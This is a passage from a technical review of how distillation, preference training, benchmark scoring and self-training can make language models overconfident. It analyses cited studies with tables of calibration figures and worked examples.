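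Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that this arrangement makes students overconfident. They ask the model to end each answer by stating its confidence as a number. The student is trained on this number too, and a teacher that has read the solution tends to give one near 1.0. The student learns to do the same without having the solution.

Their theory has three propositions. Let R be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The student's chance of answering question x correctly is μ(x) = P(R = 1 | x), and the teacher's is μ_T(x, z) = P(R = 1 | x, z).

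1. If z contains information about correctness that x lacks, no function of x alone equals μ_T(x, z). The best prediction from x under squared error is μ(x), which leaves an average error of E[Var(μ_T | x)] > 0.
2. The teacher's answers are less varied. Write A for the written answer, H for entropy (how spread out a distribution is) and I for mutual information (how much z reveals about A). Then H(A | x, z) = H(A | x) − I(A; z | x), which is smaller than H(A | x) whenever z reveals anything about the answer.
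3. If developers select z to be helpful, so that on average μ_T(x, z) is at least μ(x) and sometimes higher, then E[μ_T − μ] > 0. As a target for the student's confidence, μ_T is too high on average.

These results describe the teacher's output and don't by themselves show that the student will be overconfident. The first proposition even suggests the opposite, because a student that averaged the teacher's chances of success would state μ(x), the student's own success rate. That holds only if nobody has selected z for being helpful, a case the third proposition excludes.

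The third proposition follows almost immediately from its assumption, and it compares the teacher with the current student. Suppose a model solves a type of question 30% of the time alone (the student) and 95% of the time with a worked example (the teacher). If training raises the student's success rate to 95%, the teacher's confidence was the right target. If training raises it only to 50%, a student that copied the teacher's confidence is overconfident by 45 percentage points. As with the ShuffleNet student, the overconfidence comes from the part of the teacher's advantage that the student fails to acquire.

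The training loss can add to the problem. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps the usual roles of the teacher's and student's probabilities. A student that cannot see z then learns the exponential of the teacher's average log probability, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If there are two possible answers and the teacher gives one of them 0.99 in half of cases and 0.5 in the other half, the teacher's average probability for that answer is 0.745, but the student learns 0.91.

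### Confidence rose while the gap fell

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. Each cell gives the mean confidence, then the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
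| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.897 (+58.7) | 0.972 (+48.1) | 0.935 (+12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 (+32.4) | 0.996 (+32.0) | 0.973 (+31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 0.831 (+49.3) | 0.882 (+43.0) | 0.949 (+31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 (+36.7) | 0.981 (+30.5) | 0.985 (+30.5) |

Distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight of the paper's comparisons, although the paper says distillation widens it. Mean confidence also rose in all eight. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's mean confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The model was severely overconfident before distillation, so distillation cannot have caused most of its overconfidence.

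The results still support a weaker claim, that Qwen3-8B's rise in confidence offset part of the calibration improvement from its higher accuracy. If its accuracy had risen by the same amount while its confidence stayed at 0.897, the gap between the two would have been +40.6 points, 7.5 points smaller than it was. This fits the argument about privileged teachers, but any training that made the model more confident would have had the same effect.

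Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and uses no teacher. SDPO had a lower ECE than GRPO in three of the four settings, for example 0.157 against 0.169 for Qwen3-8B on science. If privileged information were the main source of miscalibration, SDPO should have done clearly worse than GRPO.

Calibration on unfamiliar questions should also be compared with the model's calibration before training. Qwen3-8B's ECE on science questions was 0.587 before any training and 0.599 after SDFT training on tool use alone. The paper calls the later figure a collapse, but it is only 0.012 higher.

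The evidence that discrimination suffers is more convincing, though the harm varies by setting. Zhang and colleagues measure how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, SDFT reduced this from 0.396 to 0.085 because the model gave nearly every answer the maximum confidence. The gap hardly moved, so someone tracking only the gap would have missed the loss. The measure rose in two of the other three settings and fell in one.

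### Replacing the confidence target

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces its guidance on confidence.

1. The student attempts the question K times without the privileged information, typically with K = 8.
2. A checker marks each attempt, and the share that are correct, μ̂(x) = (1/K) Σ R_k, estimates the student's own chance of success.
3. The trainer overwrites the confidence figure with μ̂(x), both in the student's answer and in the material that the teacher sees.
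4. Distillation then proceeds with the same loss as before.

If six of eight attempts succeed, the student learns to state a confidence of 0.75. The student states its confidence after the reasoning, so changing that number leaves the training signal for the reasoning almost unchanged. The trainer recomputes the estimated success rate, μ̂(x), during training because an earlier estimate would be too low for a student that has improved.

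| Model and task | Gap after SDFT | With CaOPD | Gap after SDPO | With CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | +48.1 | −11.8 | +12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | +32.0 | −0.7 | +31.1 | −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | +43.0 | +8.1 | +31.9 | +22.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | +30.5 | +17.0 | +30.5 | +11.0 |

The gap moved closer to zero every time, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. Qwen3-8B became underconfident in all four of its runs, while Olmo-3-7B remained overconfident in all of its runs. One run had a gap of only −0.7 because large errors in both directions cancelled out, and its ECE was 0.228. Discrimination on that task recovered from 0.085 to 0.555.

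The target is the success rate for a question, so right and wrong attempts at that question all receive the same figure. A student trained this way can learn which questions are hard for it, but it gets no direct signal about which of its attempts were wrong.

### A supervisor that knows less than the student

A weak supervisor may be unsure of things the student already knows, whereas a teacher with the answer key is sure of things the student cannot work out. Suppose a weak supervisor cannot follow a step in a proof and gives it a 0.6 probability of being valid, while a stronger student can see that it is valid. If the student answers correctly on all such steps but copies the 0.6, it is underconfident by 0.4.

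Copying a supervisor's confidence can therefore either increase overconfidence or reverse it. For example, if a supervisor has a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70, it is overconfident by 0.10. A distilled student that copies the 0.80 but reaches an accuracy of only 0.63 is overconfident by 0.17, while a strong student that copies the 0.80 and reaches 0.82 is underconfident by 0.02. The experiments by Kim and colleagues support the idea that confidence passes on almost unchanged, but most of the amplification in distillation comes from lost accuracy, and a strong student doesn't necessarily lose accuracy.

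That advantage may not last. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, some students larger than their teachers predicted text better than the teacher when data was limited. With enough distillation data, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A student that reproduces its supervisor's probabilities also reproduces the supervisor's gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of the student's initial ability.

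A strong student may also start out overconfident, and a less confident supervisor will not necessarily correct this. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common form of on-policy distillation barely corrects tokens to which the student already gives a high probability. If the student gives its chosen token a probability p_S and the teacher gives it p_T, the correction to that token's score is proportional to (log p_T − log p_S)(1 − p_S). With p_S = 0.99 and p_T = 0.5, the size of this expression is 0.007. In the paper's main experiment, about 72% of the tokens had a student probability above 0.9, and these tokens received 2.4% of the total training signal. The paper's alternative loss uses the plain difference p_S − p_T, which is 0.49 in the example, and raises that share to 46.5%. These are probabilities of single tokens, not whole answers, but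 the student would have to learn a supervisor's lower confidence in an answer through the same updates.

CaOPD would need changing too, because its checker has to identify correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a version without a checker, in which μ̂(x) is the share of the student's attempts that agree with the privileged teacher's answer. It worked nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.271 instead of 0.266 for Qwen3-8B on science, but that teacher had been given a correct solution. If the reference answer came from a weak supervisor, the student would learn to state how often it agrees with the supervisor, and its gap would again be agreement minus accuracy.

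## Do human raters and reward models teach language models to be overconfident?

Most people who supervise chatbots read two replies and pick the better one, rather than writing answers or probabilities themselves. They often can't check either reply. Developers train models on these choices, so preference training is the most common real case of a fallible supervisor. There is good evidence that the resulting reward favours confident wording. There is weaker evidence that it causes most of the overconfidence in finished models, because models are often overconfident before preference training begins.

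### From raters' choices to a reward

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example replies, so that it answers as an assistant. This stage is instruction tuning.
2. Raters compare replies to the same prompt and choose the better one.
3. A reward model learns to give the chosen reply a higher score than the rejected one.
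4. Reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO, adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard loss for the reward model R on a prompt x:

loss = −log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

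The reward model is trained with log loss on the rater's choice, so it is a student trained on hard labels. If raters prefer one reply to another 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Careless mistakes by raters pull this difference towards zero but do not change its sign as long as they affect fewer than half of the choices. A taste that raters share is a predictable error, and the reward model learns it.

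Unlike the earlier steps, reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest, rather than towards matching how often raters prefer something. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a fixed habit in the assistant.

### Why certainty becomes the best policy

Suppose an assistant can give the same answer flatly ("It is X") or with a hedge ("I think it is X, but I'm not sure"). Raters cannot check the answer, and they prefer the flat version 70% of the time. The flat version then earns 0.85 more reward on every question, whether the answer is right or wrong. The assistant maximises its reward by never hedging, even if it is right only 60% of the time.

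Raters who catch some errors reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose they prefer the flat version 80% of the time when the answer is right and 40% when it is wrong, and the reward model reproduces both rates. Flat wording then raises the reward by 1.39 on a right answer and lowers it by 0.41 on a wrong one. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected gain from flat wording is 1.39q − 0.41(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above about 0.23. The reward therefore favors sounding certain even when the answer is probably wrong. A reward based on a proper loss, such as the Brier score, would remove this incentive, but computing it requires knowing which answers are right.

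Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(R/β), where R is the reply's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the assistant started out using flat wording half the time, β = 1 would raise that to 70%, which exactly matches the raters' preference, and β = 0.1 would raise it to 99.98%.

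### Reward models score confident answers higher

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. When two versions of a reply differed only in that number, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high number, for good and bad replies alike. When the worse reply had the high number and the better reply had the low one, the models gave the worse reply the higher reward much more often.

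The bias appeared in every reward model they tested, though its strength varied. It was weaker without the instruction that asked for a confidence score and explained the scale. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show that raters taught the bias directly. The reward models may have generalised from a preference for confident wording. They may also have treated a low score as a defect in the reply, which would be reasonable when a sensible explanation of how to clean a car ends with "Confidence: 2".

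*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, several of them near the top of a current leaderboard, using ordinary hedges instead of numbers. It compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." A good reward model should score a right answer higher when it is stated flatly and a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. The leaderboard's top model, from the Skywork family, scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time on school mathematics, and at most 10% of the time on any of four datasets. Hedging a right answer also made the five models less likely to rank it above a wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

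The Skywork model's preference for flat answers over hedged ones hardly depended on whether it could identify the right answer. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, it scored the flat version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. This bias isn't inevitable. On one question set, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the flat version of the right answer higher 84.6% of the time when it could identify that answer but only 23.5% of the time when it couldn't, and it usually scored hedged wrong answers above flat ones.

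Much of the bias seems to come from the hedging words themselves. Fein and colleagues found a single direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged answers from unhedged ones, and removed it. Before the removal, the average penalty for hedging a correct answer was between 9 and 31 points, depending on the model. Afterwards it was less than 2, and two of the five models scored hedged answers slightly higher than unhedged ones.

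### What raters themselves prefer

Neither study observed human raters. *The Polite Liar*, a 2025 essay, argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong reply over a hedged, accurate one. This is a common explanation of overconfidence, but measurements of how human raters score hedged replies are much harder to find than measurements of how reward models do.

The closest recent evidence is about whether people act on hedges. In an experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people could accept or reject an AI partner's contributions. When the researchers added hedges to all the incorrect contributions and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect ones fell from 59% to 34%, and people's estimates of their correctness fell by 17 points. Acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges,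 13 of 42 were on correct contributions, and no change in acceptance was statistically significant.

People in that experiment treated a hedge as a sign of error. A rater who does the same will presumably give hedged replies lower marks, which is reasonable if the rater has no other way to judge. This becomes a problem when training rewards the model for dropping hedges without correcting the errors.

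Raters' other errors may not cancel out either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistent answers in two preference datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a reply was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Although this result concerns harm rather than confidence, it shows that apparent noise in human labels can contain a bias that a reward model could learn.

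Instructions can also push raters to penalize confident errors. A rubric reproduced in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a confident, entirely wrong reply 1 point out of 5 and "I don't know" 3 points. If a confident right answer earns 5, a confident guess scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when its chance of being right is above one half. But the rubric works only if whoever applies it can tell whether the reply is right, which a weak supervisor often can't do.

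### Stated confidence before and after training

Leng and colleagues also compared the confidence that two instruction-tuned models stated before and after reinforcement learning on preferences. On common-sense questions, the models gave a range of confidence scores before this training and mostly the highest scores after it.

The size of the change is easier to judge from their main experiment, which reports accuracy and ECE. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence is the sum of the two. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on its mean confidence. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the implied mean confidence, for Llama 3 8B when it had to answer without showing any reasoning.

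| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After standard PPO | After PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 12.2%, 98.3% | 11.0%, 99.4% | 10.5%, 100.0% |
| Science (SciQ) | 87.3%, 96.6% | 91.1%, 97.9% | 90.4%, 100.0% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 71.8%, 92.6% | 76.4%, 93.7% | 77.5%, 99.7% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41.1%, 87.3% | 46.5%, 89.0% | 44.1%, 98.8% |
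| Counting objects | 48.3%, 98.8% | 49.1%, 99.9% | 50.3%, 100.0% |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0%, 91.1% | 50.5%, 91.2% | 50.1%, 99.6% |

Standard PPO raised the Llama model's implied confidence on all six tests, but by less than two points. ECE fell on four of the six because accuracy rose by more than confidence did, although Leng and colleagues describe the result as worse calibration. With a second model, Mistral 7B, ECE rose on five of the six tests, by at most 1.7 points. The Llama model was already severely overconfident before reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, it was right 12% of the time and stated a confidence of about 98%.

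Standard PPO was also a weak test of the reward model's bias, because none of its training prompts asked for a confidence score. In the last column, the researchers kept the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The reward could now depend on the stated confidence, and after training, Llama gave near-certain scores to almost every answer. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on every test, so its stated confidence had become almost useless for finding errors. This is the clearest sign that a reward model's bias toward high confidence passes to the model it trains.

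Mistral changed much less under the same treatment. Its training used an initially five times stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model, and a learning rate one fifth as high. Both should slow the drift towards the number that the reward model scores highest, although the two models also differed in other ways.

### Sharper answer probabilities

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even if raters don't prefer confident wording. Suppose an assistant gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, these probabilities are calibrated, and both answers are written in the same plain style. If A scores even slightly higher than B, training moves probability towards A. The model becomes more confident in A without learning anything new about whether A is right.

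In a simple special case, the reward for an answer is c times the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gave it. The best policy then raises each starting probability to the power 1 + c/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. If that power is 2.5, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.73 and 0.8 becomes 0.97. Dividing the new model's scores by a temperature of 2.5 reverses this and restores the original probabilities exactly.

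That would explain a result that Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022. A preference-trained assistant looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the same temperature setting, 2.5, largely corrected this on three different tests. The assistant's probabilities still contained information about which answers were doubtful, and training had mostly made them too extreme. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

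Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's answer probabilities too. They then asked several preference-trained models to state their confidence, and compared this with sample agreement, which is how often the most common answer appeared in ten samples. Each cell gives the ECE of sample agreement, followed by the ECE of stated confidence.

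| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science (SciQ) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.216, 0.265 | 0.432, 0.440 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than the answer probabilities in seven of the nine cases. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped further, and cut GPT-3.5's error on the science questions to 0.065. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than the answer probabilities and still be too high, so this doesn't contradict Leng and colleagues, who compared stated confidence before and after training. Tian and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence in models that had already had that training.

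These models are old, but more recent work on smaller open models has found similar results. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and finds that base models, which have only been pretrained, are well calibrated even below a billion parameters. The exceptions include mathematics questions that the models answer with step-by-step reasoning. Post-training can break this calibration and make a model overconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the chat version of Llama 2 is more sensitive to the wording of a question than its base version. Ten matching answers to one phrasing may therefore make the model seem more certain than it is, because another phrasing could produce a different answer.

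### Damage from instruction tuning

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured LLaMA 7B's calibration after each training stage, to a level of detail that comparing only the base model with the finished assistant cannot provide. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and extra passes through the data worsened it further. The harm was greatest when they fine-tuned the whole model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and replies generated by a GPT model. An equally large sample of conversations written by volunteers did less harm. Three epochs of RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model did not make calibration significantly worse.

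This fits the average-label argument. A written reply is a hard label, and a model trained on it learns to predict what the writer would say, including the writer's certainty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Alpaca data did more harm because it was less varied. The growing damage also resembles the result of Khan and Misri's experiment, in which many passes over a small set of correct labels raised calibration error.

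The finding that RLHF did not harm calibration is less secure. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and their own results show that LoRA limits damage to calibration. The preference data came from GPT-4's rankings, so it did not directly include any human preference for certainty. They also measured answer probabilities, which might not reveal a change in wording or stated confidence.

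Later work supports the claim about instruction tuning. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised tuning alone caused miscalibration. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the recorded token to all the others, reduced the miscalibration in every combination of model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy. This is what we would expect if hard labels were part of the cause.

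Supervised tuning can also improve calibration if its labels record whether answers are right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three ways on the same tasks, including some in which the model judges answers. Supervised tuning reduced average ECE to 0.034. Reinforcement learning with GRPO left it at 0.135, slightly below where it had started, and DPO gave a similar result. The paper attributes GRPO's small improvement to higher accuracy, since discrimination hardly changed. The Qwen model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more of it didn't fix calibration, but not that it had caused the miscalibration.

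Part of the apparent damage may come from the test format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat format, which base models don't normally use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Comparing base and tuned models in different formats may therefore make an effect of the prompt look like an effect of training.

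### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfidence to a different supervisor, the benchmark. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest. If one answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, it scores 60, while the other guesses and on average scores 70 and gives 30 wrong answers. A developer who trains or selects models by this score will end up with one that guesses.

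Deducting points for mistakes reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). With k = 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for false statements cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing.

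This argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why they state 98% confidence when they are right 12% of the time. A model could guess and add "I'm only 25% sure" without losing points on an accuracy benchmark. Such a benchmark doesn't reward calibration, but it doesn't reward exaggerated confidence either, unless its grader also marks down hedged answers.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a calibrated base model will invent some facts even when its training data contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers therefore have good reason to change the model's behaviour after pretraining, and some loss of calibration may be a side effect.

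### Telling the causes apart

Raters' taste for certainty, reward sharpening and tests that reward guessing predict changes in different kinds of confidence, so experiments could separate them.

| Cause | What should change | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' taste for certainty | Wording and stated confidence | Have raters compare flat and hedged versions of the same answers, then train with and without their preference for flat wording |
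| Reward sharpening | Answer probabilities and agreement between samples | Replace raters with an automatic checker that ignores wording, and vary the penalty β |
| Tests that reward guessing | How often the model declines to answer | Deduct points for wrong answers and leave the rest of training unchanged |

The two PPO runs by Leng and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of a preference for certainty, since they differed only in their requests for confidence. They show what a biased reward model can do, but not how much of its bias came from people. The repair of calibration by adjusting temperature suggests that sharpening plays a role, but a clean test would start reinforcement learning from a model with known calibration and use rewards that ignore wording. It would also need to measure accuracy separately, because sharpening doesn't harm calibration if it raises accuracy as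 much as confidence.

A full comparison would follow one model through pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. After each stage, researchers would ask it the same questions in the same format and report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each of three confidence measures: answer probabilities, sample agreement and stated confidence. Developers of frontier models have the versions from every stage, so they could run this comparison.

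## Does overconfidence grow over repeated rounds of training on model labels?

A model can also write its own labels, or learn from labels written by the previous model in a series. Overconfidence grew over the rounds in most experiments that have measured it. The growth depends mainly on how developers turn uncertain answers into labels and which labels they keep, and repetition alone doesn't cause it.

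### Three rounds of self-training

In self-training, a model learns from a small set of trusted labels and then labels a larger set of examples. The developer adds the most confident of these pseudo-labels to the training set, retrains the model and repeats the process.

In one example, a group of sentences look alike to the model, and 70% of them are grammatical. The developer has 50 trusted labels for the group, 35 of them "yes". A model that matches the average label answers "yes" with confidence 0.70, which is calibrated. If it then gives hard labels to 100 new sentences from the group, it marks all of them "yes", so each 70% guess becomes a training target of 100%. The average label rises to (35 + 100)/150 = 0.90. The table shows what happens if the model adds another 100 labels in each round.

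| Round | Confidence with hard labels | Gap | Confidence with soft labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.94 | +0.24 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | +0.26 | 0.70 | 0 |

Accuracy stays at 0.70 because the model's answer never changes. Most of the increase in overconfidence happens in the first round, and later rounds only dilute the trusted labels further. Soft labels avoid this increase because each new label is 0.70, the same as the existing average. But they don't correct a model that is already overconfident. A model that starts at 0.90 confidence and trains only on its own soft labels stays at 0.90.

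Under the p − r rule, self-training is the extreme case of predictable errors, because the student has the same features as its supervisor and so can learn to repeat every mistake.

### Filtering by confidence

Keeping only confident labels removes some mistakes. With Model A, from the first worked example, keeping only the ten answers at 0.9 confidence raises the share of correct labels from 60% to 70%. But the three wrong labels that remain are the mistakes in which the model was most confident. Training on them as hard labels will make the model even more confident in them, so they would probably pass a stricter filter in the next round.

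Filtering pseudo-labels by a fixed confidence threshold can also distort the mix of classes. In *TK-KNN*, Botzer, Vasquez and colleagues (2023) studied models that sort customers' messages by what the customer wants. The threshold lets through mostly examples from classes that are easy to predict, so the model becomes overconfident in those classes and wrongly assigns more messages to them. Their method instead takes the same number of pseudo-labels from each class and favours examples that resemble trusted ones.

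### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use "confirmation bias" to mean a network's tendency to overfit its own wrong pseudo-labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 or 4,000 trusted labels and had it label the remaining images, updating these pseudo-labels after every epoch.

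| Training method | Error with 500 trusted labels | Error with 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With mixup and at least 16 trusted labels in every batch of 100 | 13.7% | 6.9% |

During plain training, the network's certainty in its wrong answers rose sharply. Training on blended images (mixup) reduced this effect. The certainty measure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't capture the overconfidence gap, but it does show that mistakes became harder to correct.

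The pseudo-labels in this experiment were soft, but the training loss also penalised spread-out predictions, to concentrate each soft label on one class. This penalty gradually pushes soft labels towards hard ones. The experiment therefore didn't test soft labels alone, and its result doesn't necessarily contradict the example above.

Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models*, measured calibration after each round. They started with 5,000 labelled images from STL-10, another dataset with ten classes, and added 10,000 confident hard pseudo-labels per round. They compared single networks with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of three networks.

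| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone, accuracy | 72.2% | 72.5% | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| ResNet-18 alone, gap (points) | +13.4 | +14.5 | +15.7 | +16.6 |
| Ensemble, accuracy | 70.5% | 76.5% | 76.9% | 77.4% |
| Ensemble, gap (points) | +1.8 | +2.5 | +4.2 | +7.6 |

These positive figures must be confidence minus accuracy, as we assume in the table, and so indicate overconfidence. The paper defines calibration error as accuracy minus confidence, but under that definition the three networks would have started with mean confidences of 59%, 62% and 52%, and their ensemble with 69%. Averaging the networks' probabilities can't produce a mean confidence above the average of the three.

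Both systems became more accurate and more overconfident. ResNet-18's accuracy rose by 1.9 points over the three rounds, while its mean confidence rose by 5.1. Overconfidence didn't rise in every round, since another single network's gap between confidence and accuracy reached 11.4 points in round 2 and then fell to 9.4. Some unlabelled images belonged to none of the ten classes, so any pseudo-label for them was wrong, and this may have made the overconfidence worse.

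### What makes a language model sharpen

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, ran five rounds of self-training on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In each round, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its answers. They tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. The starting model's confidence on these was already 96%, with an accuracy of 57%, so its overconfidence had little room to grow. They therefore calibrated the starting model with a temperature and applied the same temperature after the last round.

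By then the gap had grown from about zero to +4.9 points, while accuracy had fallen only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. Among the fifth of answers in which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. An overseer who checked only the answers in which the model was less confident would therefore have missed more mistakes than before.

Sumit and colleagues show that self-training doesn't always make a model more confident. If the model's labels are drawn at random from its own predicted probabilities, the average label equals its current confidence, so training on them leaves that confidence unchanged on average.

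Their standard procedure departed from this ideal in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer instead of its whole distribution. It also cut off unlikely tokens when sampling, so the sampler always took any token with a probability of at least 0.95. That applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.

The entropy of the model's own answers fell by about 20% per round under the standard procedure. Sampling without the cutoff reduced the fall to 14%, and training on each answer only once reduced it to 6%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, although the researchers ran that combination only once. That model still ended 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test, so stable entropy in written answers doesn't guarantee stable calibration elsewhere.

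In a single run testing a confidence filter, training on the more confident half of the answers left the model 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half for the same number of steps left it 0.3 points underconfident. Replacing half of the model's own answers with trusted reference answers had a surprisingly large effect, leaving it 19 points underconfident.

Work on "self-improvement" often doesn't train on the model's labels. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models criticise and revise their answers over several rounds, and found that expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise. Most of those rounds changed only the prompt, so the result doesn't show that miscalibration passed through labels. Fine-tuning improved calibration in the weaker model.

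### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues built a form of self-training into their weak-to-strong experiments. Their auxiliary confidence loss rewards the student for trusting its own answer even when the supervisor disagrees:

loss = (1 − α) CE(s, w) + α CE(s, h).

Here CE is the log loss, s is the student's probability of "yes", and w is the supervisor's soft label. The last term uses h, the student's own answer as a hard label, which is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold so that half of each batch fell above it. Since log loss is linear in the label, training with this loss is the same as training on one mixed label, (1 − α)w + αh.

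Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rose from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the accuracy gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse than with ordinary training.

The average-label argument predicts what this should do to calibration. Suppose the threshold is close to 0.5 and the student fully minimises the loss. Its confidence in its own answer is then

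α + (1 − α)a,

where a is the average probability that the supervisor gives to that answer. With α = 0.75, the student's confidence can't fall below 0.75, even if the supervisor gives its answer no chance at all.

When a supervisor gives the student's answers an average probability of 0.65, the effect of the loss depends on how accurate the student is.

| α | Student's mean confidence | Gap if the student is right 85% of the time | Gap if it is right 70% of the time |
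|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | +0.06 | +0.21 |

The loss can therefore offset the underconfidence that soft labels produce in a student that has become more accurate than its supervisor, but it makes other students overconfident. It may also make confidence a worse guide to which answers are correct, because the supervisor's labels alone determine how answers rank within the range from 0.75 to 1. The student would be least confident where the supervisor disagrees with it, including every case where the student is right.

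No study appears to have measured the calibration of students trained with this loss.

### Chains of larger and larger models

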